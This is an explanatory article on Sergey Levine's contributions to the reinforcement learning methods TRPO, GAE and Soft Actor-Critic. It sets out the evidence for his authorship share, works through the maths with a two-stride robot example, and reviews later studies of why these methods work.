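# Sergey Levine's part in TRPO, GAE and Soft Actor-Critic, and what later training methods took from them

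## What Levine contributed, and the reinforcement learning ideas behind it

Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, coauthored the papers that introduced Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE) in 2015 and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) in 2018. All three are methods for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn a high total reward. TRPO limits how much each round of learning can change the program's behaviour. GAE estimates which actions deserve credit for a reward. SAC learns from stored experience and gives the program extra reward for choosing its actions more randomly.

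Levine was a postdoctoral researcher on TRPO and GAE and worked closely with their lead author, John Schulman, then a doctoral student in Pieter Abbeel's group at Berkeley. By the time of SAC, he was a professor and one of two advisers to the lead author, Tuomas Haarnoja. None of the three papers lists individual contributions, so the evidence for Levine's share is mostly circumstantial.

### The ideas, on a robot that takes two strides

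Suppose a walking robot has two strides to cover as much ground as it can. A short stride covers one metre and is safe. A long stride covers two metres, but four times in five the robot then falls and can go no further. The *state* is whatever the decision depends on, here whether the robot is upright and how many strides remain. The *action* is the choice of stride, and the *reward* is the distance that stride covers. The *policy*, π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In modern methods this rule is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The robot begins with a policy that picks each stride with probability one half.

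The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, and the *value function* V(s) is the expected return from a state. With one stride left and the robot upright, V is 1.5 metres. Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking a particular action in a state and then following the policy. For the first stride, Q is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 for a short stride and 2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.3 for a long one, so V is 2.4. The *advantage* is Q minus V: +0.1 for the short stride and −0.1 for the long one.

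Many methods also discount later rewards by a factor gamma per step, and this can change which opening stride is better. At a gamma of 0.8, the long one is worth 2.24 and the other 2.2.

A *policy gradient* method moves θ in the direction that raises the expected return. Schulman (2016), in *Optimizing Expectations*, his doctoral thesis, derives the formula from the probability of a whole run. That probability is a product of the policy's choice probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms vanish on differentiation because they do not depend on θ. What remains, for a run with total reward R, is

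$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\, R\Big].$$

So the learner needs no model of the robot's physics. It tries the policy out and makes each action it took more likely in proportion to how well the run went. Two changes cut the noise without shifting the average. Rewards that came before an action cannot be its doing, so they drop out. The learner may also subtract from the remaining return any baseline that depends only on the state, because the gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's own actions. With V as the baseline, R gives way to an estimate of the advantage:

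$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\, A(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Considerable noise remains. In one run out of twenty, the robot takes a long stride, stays up, and takes another, covering 4 metres. The expected distance is 2.4 metres, so the first long stride looks 1.6 metres better than average, although its true advantage is −0.1. Getting the sign right requires averaging over many runs.

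The learner does not know V either, and has to estimate it. *Actor-critic* methods train a network to do this, the critic, alongside the policy network, the actor. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that a critic's estimates are less noisy than actual returns but introduce bias, which can make the learner settle on a poor policy however much data it has.

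The formula averages over the actions of the *current* policy, so runs collected under an earlier policy no longer give the right average. If the robot learns to open with a short stride nine times in ten, its expected return rises to 2.48, while its old runs still average 2.4. *On-policy* methods discard the old runs and collect new ones, while *off-policy* methods keep them. A record such as "long stride, two metres, fell" stays true of the robot whichever policy chose the stride, so a learner can still use it to estimate Q. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) classes TRPO as on-policy and gives its reliance on new samples as one reason it needs so much data.

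*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

If the robot's opening choice goes from 50/50 to 60/40, the divergence of the old policy from the new is about 0.02. If it goes from 50/50 to 90/10, the divergence is 0.51. The order of the policies matters, and swapping them changes the 90/10 result to 0.37. TRPO uses this measure to define a *trust region*, the set of new policies close enough to the old one for estimates from the old data to be reliable.

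In his thesis, Schulman lists three problems with the plain policy gradient method. It needed a great many samples, no single step size worked throughout training, and the policy often became nearly deterministic early on, which a simple bonus for randomness usually failed to prevent. TRPO addresses the step size, and GAE reduces the noise that makes so many samples necessary. SAC, two years after the thesis, addressed the need for samples by reusing old data and made randomness part of the objective.

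### The record of authorship

Levine received his doctorate from Stanford in 2014 and joined the Berkeley faculty in fall 2016, according to L4DC's conference biography, *Sergey Levine*. In a 2023 podcast interview with the AI company Imbue, he said he took a postdoc with Abbeel after the doctorate. He had come to machine learning from computer animation late in his doctoral studies, and hardly anyone in the field knew him. Before joining the Berkeley faculty, he also held a post at the University of Washington, the affiliation he gives in *Guided Policy Search via Approximate Mirror Descent*, a paper with William Montgomery. TRPO and GAE both date from 2015 and list him at Berkeley, which fits only his postdoc.

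By custom in machine learning, the first author did most of the work, the last author supervised it, and the people in between contributed in roughly descending order. Levine is second of five on TRPO, third of five on GAE and last of four on SAC. The custom is loose, though. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) lists Levine second in both its preprint and conference versions, but the preprint has Philipp Moritz third and Abbeel last, and the conference version swaps them. It is unlikely that anyone's contribution changed to match.

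Schulman's thesis is better evidence. In the acknowledgements, he says he did all of the work with his adviser, Abbeel, and names Levine and Moritz as "my closest collaborators on the main work in the thesis". The thesis has three research chapters, on TRPO, GAE and a more general framework for computing gradients. Schulman credits the discussions behind the general framework to Abbeel, Nicolas Heess and Theophane Weber, not to Levine or Moritz, so "the main work" is very probably TRPO and GAE. Levine was not on the thesis committee, as one would expect of someone who had been a postdoc. The chapters themselves contain no personal credits, only a note that earlier versions had appeared as papers.

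Levine's supervisory role is explicit for SAC. Haarnoja and Levine (2019) signed *Soft Actor-Critic*, a post on Google's research blog, as "Student Researcher" and "Faculty Advisor". Wevolver's *Tuomas Haarnoja*, a profile in Haarnoja's own words, names Abbeel and Levine as his doctoral advisers. The author list of a longer follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* by Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, also suggests a supervisory role. The first three of its eleven names are starred, a usual mark of equal contribution, while Abbeel and Levine appear unstarred at the end. The follow-up work also extended beyond the university. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Soft actor critic*, say that Berkeley and Google Brain developed the algorithm jointly, although the original paper lists all four authors at Berkeley alone.

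A supervisor may contribute anything from the central idea to a few comments on a draft, so Levine's job title alone doesn't establish how much he contributed. He probably did more than comment on a draft, because he had been publishing on maximum-entropy methods for five years by then.

### What the two men recall

In the Imbue interview, Levine recalls Schulman as a student who had been extending geometry-based robotics to ropes and cloth. Levine began working on how they could replace that approach with neural networks that learn the whole task, and he says he deliberately wanted the design to be a little extreme. He says only that "we did some algorithms work there" about what followed. He credits Schulman with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), TRPO's simpler successor.

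This reads as if Levine helped set the direction. Schulman's chronology complicates that a little, because he dates the start of his thesis work to 2013, before Levine had finished at Stanford. He says the work began with a realisation that deep learning would succeed in reinforcement learning as it had in speech and vision, but he does not say whose realisation it was. Both accounts can be true, and neither man says who proposed TRPO's constraint or GAE's estimator.

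Levine once believed that robots, like people, might learn from scratch, but he would now tell his younger self to take prior knowledge more seriously, according to 机器之心's *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗* (2026), a Chinese report of his interview on the Peterman Pod. His example is a room full of robot arms at Google, which learned to grasp objects and then had trouble building on that skill. The TRPO paper dates from the period when he held the earlier view, and it presents learning to walk from scratch, with minimal prior knowledge, as a strength.

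### What Levine brought from earlier work

During his doctorate, Levine developed *guided policy search* with his adviser, Vladlen Koltun, and they published it in 2013. A network that searches for a good policy unaided tends to get stuck on a mediocre one, so guided policy search gives it better examples. *Exploring Deep and Recurrent Architectures for Optimal Control* (2013) describes the steps. A trajectory optimiser, which plans motions from the known physics, builds a distribution over good trajectories, and the network first learns to imitate samples from it. The algorithm then alternates between improving the network's estimated return and collecting more runs from the network.

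Many of the samples don't come from the current policy, so the return estimate has to reweight them, a technique called importance sampling. In the two-stride example, a robot that has moved from 50/50 to 90/10 would count each old run that opened with a short stride 1.8 times and each that opened with a long one 0.2 times.

The trajectory distribution itself solves a *maximum-entropy* problem, where entropy, H, measures how random a distribution is. For a cost ℓ over trajectories τ, the problem is to find the distribution p that minimises

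$$\mathbb{E}_p[\ell(\tau)] - H(p(\tau)).$$

The solution varies its actions as widely as it can while keeping the cost low, so it varies them less where mistakes add more to the cost. SAC maximizes reward plus weighted entropy, which is the same form of objective with the sign reversed. Haarnoja and colleagues cite the 2013 paper and *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) for using a maximum-entropy distribution to steer learning towards high reward. In the 2015 paper, Levine, Chelsea Finn, Trevor Darrell and Abbeel extended guided policy search to camera images.

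The link to TRPO runs through a paper from the start of the postdoc. In 2014 Levine and Abbeel, in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*, dropped the requirement that the optimiser know the physics. Their algorithm tries a controller out a few times, fits a simple linear model to what happened at each time step, and computes a better controller from the model. The trouble is that the model holds only near the runs it came from, while the new controller may go anywhere, including into states where the robot is unstable and the model is wrong. So they capped the change:

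$$\min_p\ \mathbb{E}_p[\ell(\tau)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\tau)\,\|\,\hat p(\tau)) \le \epsilon,$$

where p̂ is the previous trajectory distribution.

The method worked well on difficult tasks. In one simulation, a network had to push a peg into a hole without knowing exactly where the hole was. It trained on four hole positions and learned to search for the hole by moving the peg along the surface. The same strategy also worked for four new positions. No other method in the comparison succeeded on both sets.

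To solve the capped problem, Levine and Abbeel put a multiplier η on the constraint and divide through by it. This gives another maximum-entropy problem, with the cost changed to ℓ/η − log p̂. A penalty for leaving the old behaviour therefore amounts to an entropy bonus plus a preference for actions the old controller was likely to take. Levine had thus used TRPO's kind of constraint and SAC's kind of objective in a single derivation before either paper existed.

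This similarity may not mean that TRPO took the idea from Levine. The TRPO paper cites the 2014 constraint but says its own has a different purpose. Levine and Abbeel wanted to keep the policy where a learned model of the dynamics was valid, and TRPO learns no such model. TRPO also reverses the order of the divergence, putting the old policy first. The 2014 paper credits this type of update to several earlier authors, including Bagnell and Schneider in 2003, and the TRPO paper cites some of the same work, so Schulman could have found the idea without Levine's help. Levine's 2013 paper, like TRPO, trained networks to swim, hop and walk in simulation, but these are obvious motions to try.

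Guided policy search is also only a partial precursor to SAC, because the two methods use entropy differently. SAC rewards the policy for its entropy, whereas guided policy search used entropy to generate good examples for a network whose real target was low cost. Levine and Abbeel even found it useful to penalise the network's entropy, because this sped up convergence and made the policy more deterministic.

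## TRPO and GAE: limiting each update and estimating advantages

A policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the parameters θ, but not how far. Short steps waste data, because an on-policy method discards its runs after each update, but a long step can do lasting damage. If the new policy makes a walking robot fall immediately, the next batch of runs contains little except falls, which gives the learner almost no data from which to relearn walking.

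The distance moved in θ also doesn't reliably show how much the behaviour changes, a weakness of policy gradient methods that *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) points out. Suppose the two-stride robot has a single parameter θ and takes a long stride with probability 1/(1+e^(−θ)). Raising θ from 0 to 1 increases that probability from 50% to 73%, a KL divergence of 0.12. Raising θ from 5 to 6 increases it from 99.3% to 99.8%, a divergence about fifty times smaller. TRPO therefore measures the size of its steps by KL divergence.

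### The surrogate objective and the improvement bound

TRPO's theory starts from an exact formula that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. Write η(π) for the expected discounted return of a policy π. For any new policy π̃,

$$\eta(\tilde\pi)-\eta(\pi)=\sum_s \rho_{\tilde\pi}(s)\,\bar A(s),\qquad \bar A(s)=\sum_a A_\pi(s,a)\,\tilde\pi(a|s),$$

where ρ(s) measures how often a policy visits state s, with later visits discounted, and Ā(s) is the average advantage of the actions the new policy would choose there. The advantages are those of the old policy, so the learner can estimate them from runs it already has. It cannot know how often the new policy will visit each state without trying that policy out. So it uses the old policy's visits instead, and the result is the *surrogate objective*, L. At the old policy, L has the same value and the same gradient as the true return, so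 a small enough step that improves L also improves the return.

The two-stride robot shows what happens when the update is large. Suppose it cannot tell its first stride from its last, so that one probability x of a long stride governs both. At x = 0.5 the expected return is 2.4 metres. At x = 0.6 the surrogate predicts 2.44, close to the true return of 2.43. At x = 1 it predicts 2.6, but the true return is back at 2.4. The prediction is too high because it still uses the old policy's 60% chance of reaching the last stride upright, whereas a robot that always opens with a long stride gets there upright in only 20% of runs. The true return is highest at x = 0.75, but the surrogate keeps rising beyond that point.

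Kakade and Langford had bounded this error only for new policies that mix the old one with another in a fixed proportion, which is awkward to do with neural networks. In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any policy that chooses its actions at random:

$$\eta(\tilde\pi)\ \ge\ L_\pi(\tilde\pi)-C\,D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\tilde\pi),\qquad C=\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

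D^max is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

In one of the TRPO paper's two proofs, the old and new policies draw on the same random numbers, so that in each state they pick different actions with probability at most α. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first time they differ. Its error comes only from runs in which they differ at least twice, so it grows with α². The smallest possible α² is never more than the KL divergence, so the KL divergence can replace α² in the bound.

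An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update can never make the policy worse. The right-hand side equals η(π) when the policy is unchanged, so its maximum is at least η(π), and the new policy's true return is at least that maximum.

C is so large that learning would be safe but far too slow. With a gamma of 0.99 and an ε of 1, C is 39,600, so the penalty for a KL divergence of 0.01 is 396. By the inequalities used in the proof, a change of that size could raise the surrogate by at most 20, so the algorithm would never make it. The gain can outweigh the penalty only when the divergence is below about 0.000026, which is nearly 400 times smaller.

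### The practical algorithm

TRPO replaces the penalty with a limit:

$$\max_\theta\ L_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta_{\text{old}},\theta)\le\delta,$$

where the bar stands for an average over the states the old policy visited. Schulman and colleagues set δ to 0.01 in all the locomotion experiments, enough for a 50/50 choice to become about 57/43. They use an average because a separate limit for every state would be impractical to enforce. An average leaves room for a drastic change in a few states, however, and a δ of 0.01 is far looser than the theory allows. The theory also assumes exact advantages, which no learner has. The proof therefore covers the idealised scheme and not this one, and the paper describes steady improvement under TRPO only as a tendency.

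TRPO begins each update by running the current policy. It estimates Q for each action by summing the discounted rewards that followed. Using Q instead of the advantage changes the objective only by a constant. TRPO then weights each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, as in the importance sampling Levine had used in guided policy search.

To find the best θ within the limit, TRPO approximates the surrogate by a linear function with gradient g and the KL divergence by a quadratic with matrix F, the Fisher information matrix. The best direction is then s = F⁻¹g. For the 33,500-parameter network that TRPO used on Atari games, F would have over a billion entries. TRPO avoids storing F by using the *conjugate gradient* method, which needs only the product of F with one vector at a time. Ten iterations were enough, and estimating F from a tenth of the data kept the amount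 of computation close to that needed for g.

The algorithm next multiplies the step s by √(2δ/sᵀFs), so that the quadratic reaches the limit. In the one-parameter example, this allows a move of 0.28 from θ = 0 but 1.7 from θ = 5. The quadratic is only an approximation, and moving 1.7 from θ = 5 back towards even odds would produce a true divergence of nearly 0.02, almost double the limit. TRPO therefore finishes with a *line search*, which shortens the step until the true divergence is within the limit and the surrogate has improved. Without it, Schulman and colleagues occasionally saw steps that made the policy much worse.

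Most of these techniques existed before TRPO. Kakade's 2001 *natural policy gradient* moves in the same direction, F⁻¹g, but uses a step size fixed in advance. Several earlier methods, including Levine and Abbeel's, had limited the KL divergence at each update. TRPO contributed the extended bound and an efficient way to enforce the limit for large neural networks.

### What the TRPO experiments found

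The main tests used three simulated robots that move in a plane: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The reward was for forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort, and the hopper and walker also received a bonus for staying upright. The policy networks had between 364 and 8,206 parameters. Schulman and colleagues ran each algorithm five times per robot and added the standard cart-pole task, in which a moving cart balances a pole, as an easy baseline.

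"Trust Region Policy Optimization" tested two ways of collecting data. *Single path* uses ordinary runs. *Vine* restarts the simulator from states along a run and tries several actions from each, which gives less noisy estimates but is rarely possible outside a simulator. Both versions of TRPO solved every task. The natural policy gradient did well on the cart-pole and the swimmer, but never got the hopper or the walker to move forward, even with the best of several step sizes. This is the paper's most informative comparison because the natural gradient and single-path TRPO differ mainly in how they set the step size.

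The experiments also tested the switch from limiting the largest divergence to limiting the average. A version that limited the largest learned slightly more slowly but reached similar final performance. That version was tractable only on the cart-pole, where the policy had six parameters, so the result is little evidence about how the two limits compare on large networks.

The results on Atari games, played from screen images, were mixed. Schulman and colleagues ran each version once on each of seven games and had no time to measure how much the scores varied between runs. Both versions scored 20.9 on Pong, compared with 20.0 for deep Q-learning, the best-known earlier method. On Breakout, single path scored 10.8 and vine 34.2, while deep Q-learning scored 168. Single path beat deep Q-learning on four of the seven games, two of them narrowly. Neither version beat a third method, which learned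 from a planning program, on any game. Schulman and colleagues based their case for TRPO on its generality, since the same method had also trained robots to walk and the other methods were designed for games.

### Generalized Advantage Estimation

TRPO in this form had no critic. To average out the noise in its returns, it used a million simulated time steps per update for the hopper and walker. GAE adds a critic, V, so that each update needs fewer time steps.

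The building block is the one-step error,

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

which compares what the critic expected in a state with the reward that arrived plus what it expects next. If V were exact, δ would on average equal the advantage of the action. V is never exact, so the learner may prefer to wait and see more real rewards before relying on it. Adding up k successive errors, each discounted, cancels the values in between:

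$$\hat A^{(k)}_t=\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l\delta_{t+l}=\Big(\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l r_{t+l}\Big)+\gamma^kV(s_{t+k})-V(s_t).$$

A larger k means more real rewards and less reliance on the critic. GAE doesn't choose one k but averages over all of them, giving the k-step estimate a weight of (1−λ)λ^(k−1), where λ lies between 0 and 1. The error δ at l steps ahead appears in every estimate with k greater than l, and those weights add up to λ^l. The average therefore reduces to

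$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

Suppose a three-step run has rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and critic values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. With a gamma of 1, the one-step errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The first action's estimated advantage is 0.1 with λ = 0, 0.47 with λ = 0.95, and 0.5 with λ = 1.

If the critic had put the second state at 0.9 instead of 0.6, the estimate would be 0.3 higher, at 0.4, with λ = 0, only 0.015 higher with λ = 0.95, and unchanged with λ = 1. If bad luck had made the final reward 0 instead of 1, the estimate would be unchanged with λ = 0, but would fall by 0.9 with λ = 0.95 and by 1 with λ = 1. So a low λ adds bias from the critic's mistakes, while a high λ adds variance from the noise of later events.

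In a run this short, a lambda of 0.95 removes hardly any of the effect of luck. It helps in long runs, where, with a gamma of 0.99, the weights fade over roughly 17 steps instead of about 100 with gamma alone.

Lowering either gamma or λ reduces noise, but the two introduce bias differently. In the GAE paper, Schulman and colleagues treat the undiscounted total reward as the true goal, so a gamma below 1 introduces bias even if the critic is perfect, while a λ below 1 does so only to the extent that the critic is wrong. They suggest this is probably why the best λ in their experiments was lower than the best gamma.

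The GAE paper credits the formula to earlier work by Paweł Wawrzyński (2009) and to Kimura and Kobayashi (1998), in *An Analysis of Actor/Critic Algorithms Using Eligibility Traces*. An eligibility trace is a fading record of recent actions, which lets each new error adjust the actions that led up to it. This produces the same weighted sum step by step during the run. In a journal version of the work, Kimura and Kobayashi (2000) focus on critics with imperfect value functions, the same problem that λ addresses. The GAE paper's claimed contributions are a more general analysis, which allows the estimator to work with batch methods such as TRPO, and a trust region for training the critic, which keeps it from overfitting the latest batch.

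The algorithm updates the policy before the critic. If the critic were updated first and fitted the new runs perfectly, every δ would be zero and the policy would have nothing to learn from.

### What the GAE experiments found

These experiments all used TRPO for the policy updates and varied gamma and λ, so they test the estimator but don't compare the whole method with other methods. On the cart-pole task, the best results, averaged over 21 random seeds, came with gamma between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99.

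The harder test was a simulated two-legged robot in three dimensions, with 10 motorised joints. The policy and the critic were separate networks with over 10,000 parameters each. Across nine random seeds, the best λ was between 0.96 and 0.99, and after 1,000 updates the robot ran with a fast, stable gait. Each update used 50,000 time steps of 0.01 seconds, so training took 5.8 days of simulated experience. Schulman and colleagues thought this was short enough that a real robot could plausibly learn the same way, if someone could reset it after each fall and keep it from damaging itself.

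Two further tasks had five seeds each and a narrower range of settings. A four-legged robot learned to walk best with a critic and a λ of 0.96. When the two-legged robot had to stand up from the floor, the critic always helped, but a λ of 0.96 did no better than a λ of 1. The benefit on that task came from using the critic as a baseline, which older methods already did. A λ of 0 did badly enough that Schulman and colleagues expected critics that learn Q to struggle too, which SAC later tested.

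### Do trust regions explain the results?

TRPO's theory suggests that each update improves the policy because the surrogate is accurate near the old policy and the limit keeps the new policy near it. Several later studies measured whether this happens in practice.

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) examined TRPO and its successor PPO on simulated robots, with about 2,000 time steps per update, the usual number by then. The gradients used in training were a poor match for a near-exact gradient computed from ten million steps, and were sometimes uncorrelated or even negatively correlated with it. The critic's value estimates were off by about 50%. Early in training the surrogate tracked the true reward, but later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the reward.

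When they used around a million steps per update, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much more closely, but PPO's still did not. The original TRPO experiments also used a million steps per update for the hopper and walker, so the finding is mainly a criticism of running TRPO on small batches, and much less of the 2015 results. Even the inaccurate critic helped considerably, since agents trained without any baseline earned nearly ten times less reward.

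The same group then asked how much the choice of method matters. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, confirmed that TRPO keeps the average divergence within its limit. But standard PPO code also contains extras that its paper barely mentions, such as rescaling the rewards and initialising the networks in a particular way. They trained at least 80 agents for each combination of method and task:

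| Average reward | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The extras mattered more than the choice between TRPO and PPO on all three tasks. After Engstrom and colleagues tuned the extras, PPO also did well without clipping, its way of limiting each update. This undermines the idea that PPO's success comes from a better trust region. It is weaker evidence about TRPO's limit, because they never removed it.

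Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, propose instead that TRPO and PPO do well because they train the critic more. The plain policy gradient usually trains the critic for one step per batch, whereas common TRPO implementations train it for between 5 and 80. With 50 or more critic steps, the plain method matched PPO on three simulated robots and beat it on the two most complex, with five seeds each. Wang and colleagues also point out that TRPO's bound favours tiny steps, yet the solution to its approximate problem always lies at the edge of the trust region, so the algorithm tries to take the largest step allowed.

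This is good evidence that a plain method with a well-trained critic can do without an explicit limit, but not that large steps are harmless. The plain method makes only one policy update per batch, at a small learning rate, and on the hopper it stayed within the bounds that PPO is meant to keep to but often exceeds. Wang and colleagues found that high learning rates hurt it. Critic training also can't explain TRPO's original win over the natural gradient, because single-path TRPO had no learned critic. The limit looks like a dependable way to choose a step size, but one that a well-tuned learning rate can often replace.

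The same study's results are fairly favorable to GAE. The "plain" method used GAE throughout, with a λ of 0.95. Raising λ to 1 cut PPO's reward by more than 40% on two of the three robots tested. On the same two robots, it cut the plain method's reward by about 10% when that method's critic had 100 training steps. All of this evidence comes from simulated robots, and Wang and colleagues decline to extend their conclusion to language models.

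TRPO is still respected in the field despite these doubts. In 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning, which had published the paper ten years earlier, gave it an honourable mention for the *Test of Time Award*. The award went to Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy for batch normalization, a technique for training deep networks faster.

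## Soft Actor-Critic: reusing old experience and rewarding randomness

Because TRPO needs fresh data for every update, the two-legged robot in the GAE experiments took about 50 million time steps to learn to run. Collecting that much data is practical in simulation but hard on a real robot. Learning Q instead lets the learner reuse old data.

In an appendix to the GAE paper, Schulman and colleagues gave two reasons for not using a learned Q. Q takes the action as input as well as the state, so it is harder to learn than V. A learned Q also has no equivalent of λ, so the method has to rely on the critic's estimate after a single step, as with a λ of 0, which had proved too biased. They acknowledged that other groups had made such methods work with careful tuning, but on problems with far fewer dimensions. SAC, which Levine and Abbeel also coauthored, used a learned Q to control a simulated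 humanoid with 21 action dimensions, about twice as many as GAE's two-legged robot had.

### From soft Q-learning to SAC

One of the methods Schulman and colleagues had in mind was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). It trains a Q-network on stored experience and trains an actor to output the action the Q-network rates highest. DDPG needs relatively little data but is notoriously sensitive to its settings. Its actor is deterministic, so DDPG explores only through noise added to the actions.

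*Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* makes randomness part of the goal. The policy maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\Big],$$

where the temperature α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. The idea is older than Levine's work on it, and the SAC paper cites Brian Ziebart and colleagues (2008) among its sources. The objective does more than reward a random choice now. It also rewards the policy for reaching states where it can afford to act randomly later.

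If Q includes this future entropy, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). If a state has two actions with Q-values of 1 and 0, the policy chooses the better one 73% of the time when the temperature α is 1, more than 99.9% of the time when it is 0.1, and about 52% of the time when it is 10.

With two actions, these probabilities are easy to compute. But a robot's joints can move by any amount, and there is no general way to draw actions from exp(Q/α) when Q is a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced *soft Q-learning*, which trains a second network to turn random noise into approximately the right mix of actions. Training pushes the sampled actions towards higher Q and away from each other. Without the push away from each other, they would collapse onto the best action,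 and the method would be DDPG with entropy added to its critic.

Soft Q-learning explored well. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to choose between two passages in a maze, one blocked further along. Every soft Q-learning run found the open passage, compared with 60% of DDPG runs. But the method depended on how well the sampling network matched its target. According to the SAC paper, maximum-entropy methods of this kind also generally did no better than DDPG when learning a task from scratch.

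SAC removes that dependence by estimating Q for its current policy and then improving that policy. Soft Q-learning instead estimates Q for the best possible policy, which the sampling network then has to imitate. SAC's approach works with a simple policy, and Haarnoja and colleagues used a Gaussian distribution, squashed to fit the allowed range of actions. It is easy to sample from, but it gives up most of soft Q-learning's ability to spread its choices across several different good actions.

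### How the algorithm works

After each action, SAC stores a record of the state, action, reward and next state in a *replay buffer*, which holds up to a million records. It then updates its networks using 256 records drawn at random from the buffer.

The critic learns to predict the target

$$y=r+\gamma V(s'),\qquad V(s')=\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\big].$$

V is the *soft value*, the expected Q plus the weighted entropy. In the two-action example at a temperature of 1, it is 0.73 + 0.58 = 1.31, which is more than the policy would get by always taking the better action. If a stored record has a reward of 0.5 and leads to that state, its target at a gamma of 0.99 is 1.80. The reward and next state come from the record, but SAC draws the next action a′ from the current policy, so old data can still give the value of the new policy.

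The actor is trained to choose actions with a high Q, so it favors actions whose value the critic overestimates. To counter this, SAC trains two Q-networks and uses the smaller of their estimates, a remedy taken from TD3, a method by Scott Fujimoto, Herke van Hoof and David Meger (2018). SAC could also learn the hardest task with a single Q-network, but two made training much faster.

Another danger is that the targets depend on the network being trained, so each update also shifts them. SAC therefore computes its targets from a *target network*, a copy that moves only 0.5% of the way towards the current network at each update. The first paper also had a separate network for V, which Haarnoja and colleagues dropped as unnecessary in the follow-up paper.

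The actor's update moves the policy towards exp(Q/α), by minimising

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\Big\|\,\frac{\exp(Q(s,\cdot)/\alpha)}{Z(s)}\Big),$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one and has no effect on the gradient. This is the same as minimising the average of α log π − Q. Because Q is a neural network, SAC can calculate how a small change in the action would change Q, and adjust the policy accordingly. The policy gradient in TRPO has no such information and learns only from how well the sampled actions turned out.

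Haarnoja and colleagues prove that alternating between evaluating the policy and improving it converges to the best policy of the chosen type. The proof covers the tabular case, where every state and action has a separate entry, and it requires finitely many actions and each step to be carried out in full. The experiments used continuous actions, neural networks and partial steps, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

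SAC's target uses only one step of reward before adding the critic's estimate, as GAE does when λ is 0. So SAC still has the bias that worried Schulman and colleagues. It probably made the bias tolerable by training the critic on a large store of past experience and taking the lower of two estimates, although no experiment in either SAC paper tests this explanation.

### The benchmark results of 2018

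In the first paper, Haarnoja and colleagues compared SAC with DDPG, PPO, TD3 and soft Q-learning on six simulated robots, from a hopper with 3 action dimensions to a humanoid with 21. They trained each method five times per task. SAC did about as well as the others on the easier tasks, and learned faster and ended with higher returns on the harder ones. DDPG made no progress on a four-legged robot called Ant or on either of the two humanoids. Soft Q-learning learned every task, but more slowly than SAC and with worse final results.

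The comparison somewhat favoured SAC. Haarnoja and colleagues tuned SAC's reward scale to the task. They also tested SAC with its average action, which usually earns more than an action sampled from the policy, but tested soft Q-learning with randomly sampled actions.

Soft Actor-Critic tests what entropy contributes by comparing SAC with a deterministic version that has no entropy terms and a fixed amount of exploration noise. On the 21-dimensional humanoid, the deterministic version's five runs varied widely, while SAC's were consistent. This is good evidence that entropy stabilises training on a very hard task. But on the other five tasks, the deterministic version did about as well as SAC. It was essentially DDPG with two Q-networks and a few smaller changes, and it learned Ant and the other humanoid, where DDPG had failed. Most of SAC's advantage over DDPG on those tasks therefore came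 from something other than entropy.

### Setting the temperature

SAC's main weakness was its sensitivity to the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by ten. On Ant, small rewards left the policy almost uniformly random, while large ones made it nearly deterministic early on, so it got stuck on a mediocre gait. The right scale differed between tasks and changed during training as the policy received higher rewards.

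In the follow-up paper, Haarnoja and colleagues had the algorithm choose the temperature itself. The user sets a target for the policy's average entropy, H̄, and SAC adjusts α to minimise

$$J(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)-\alpha\bar H\big].$$

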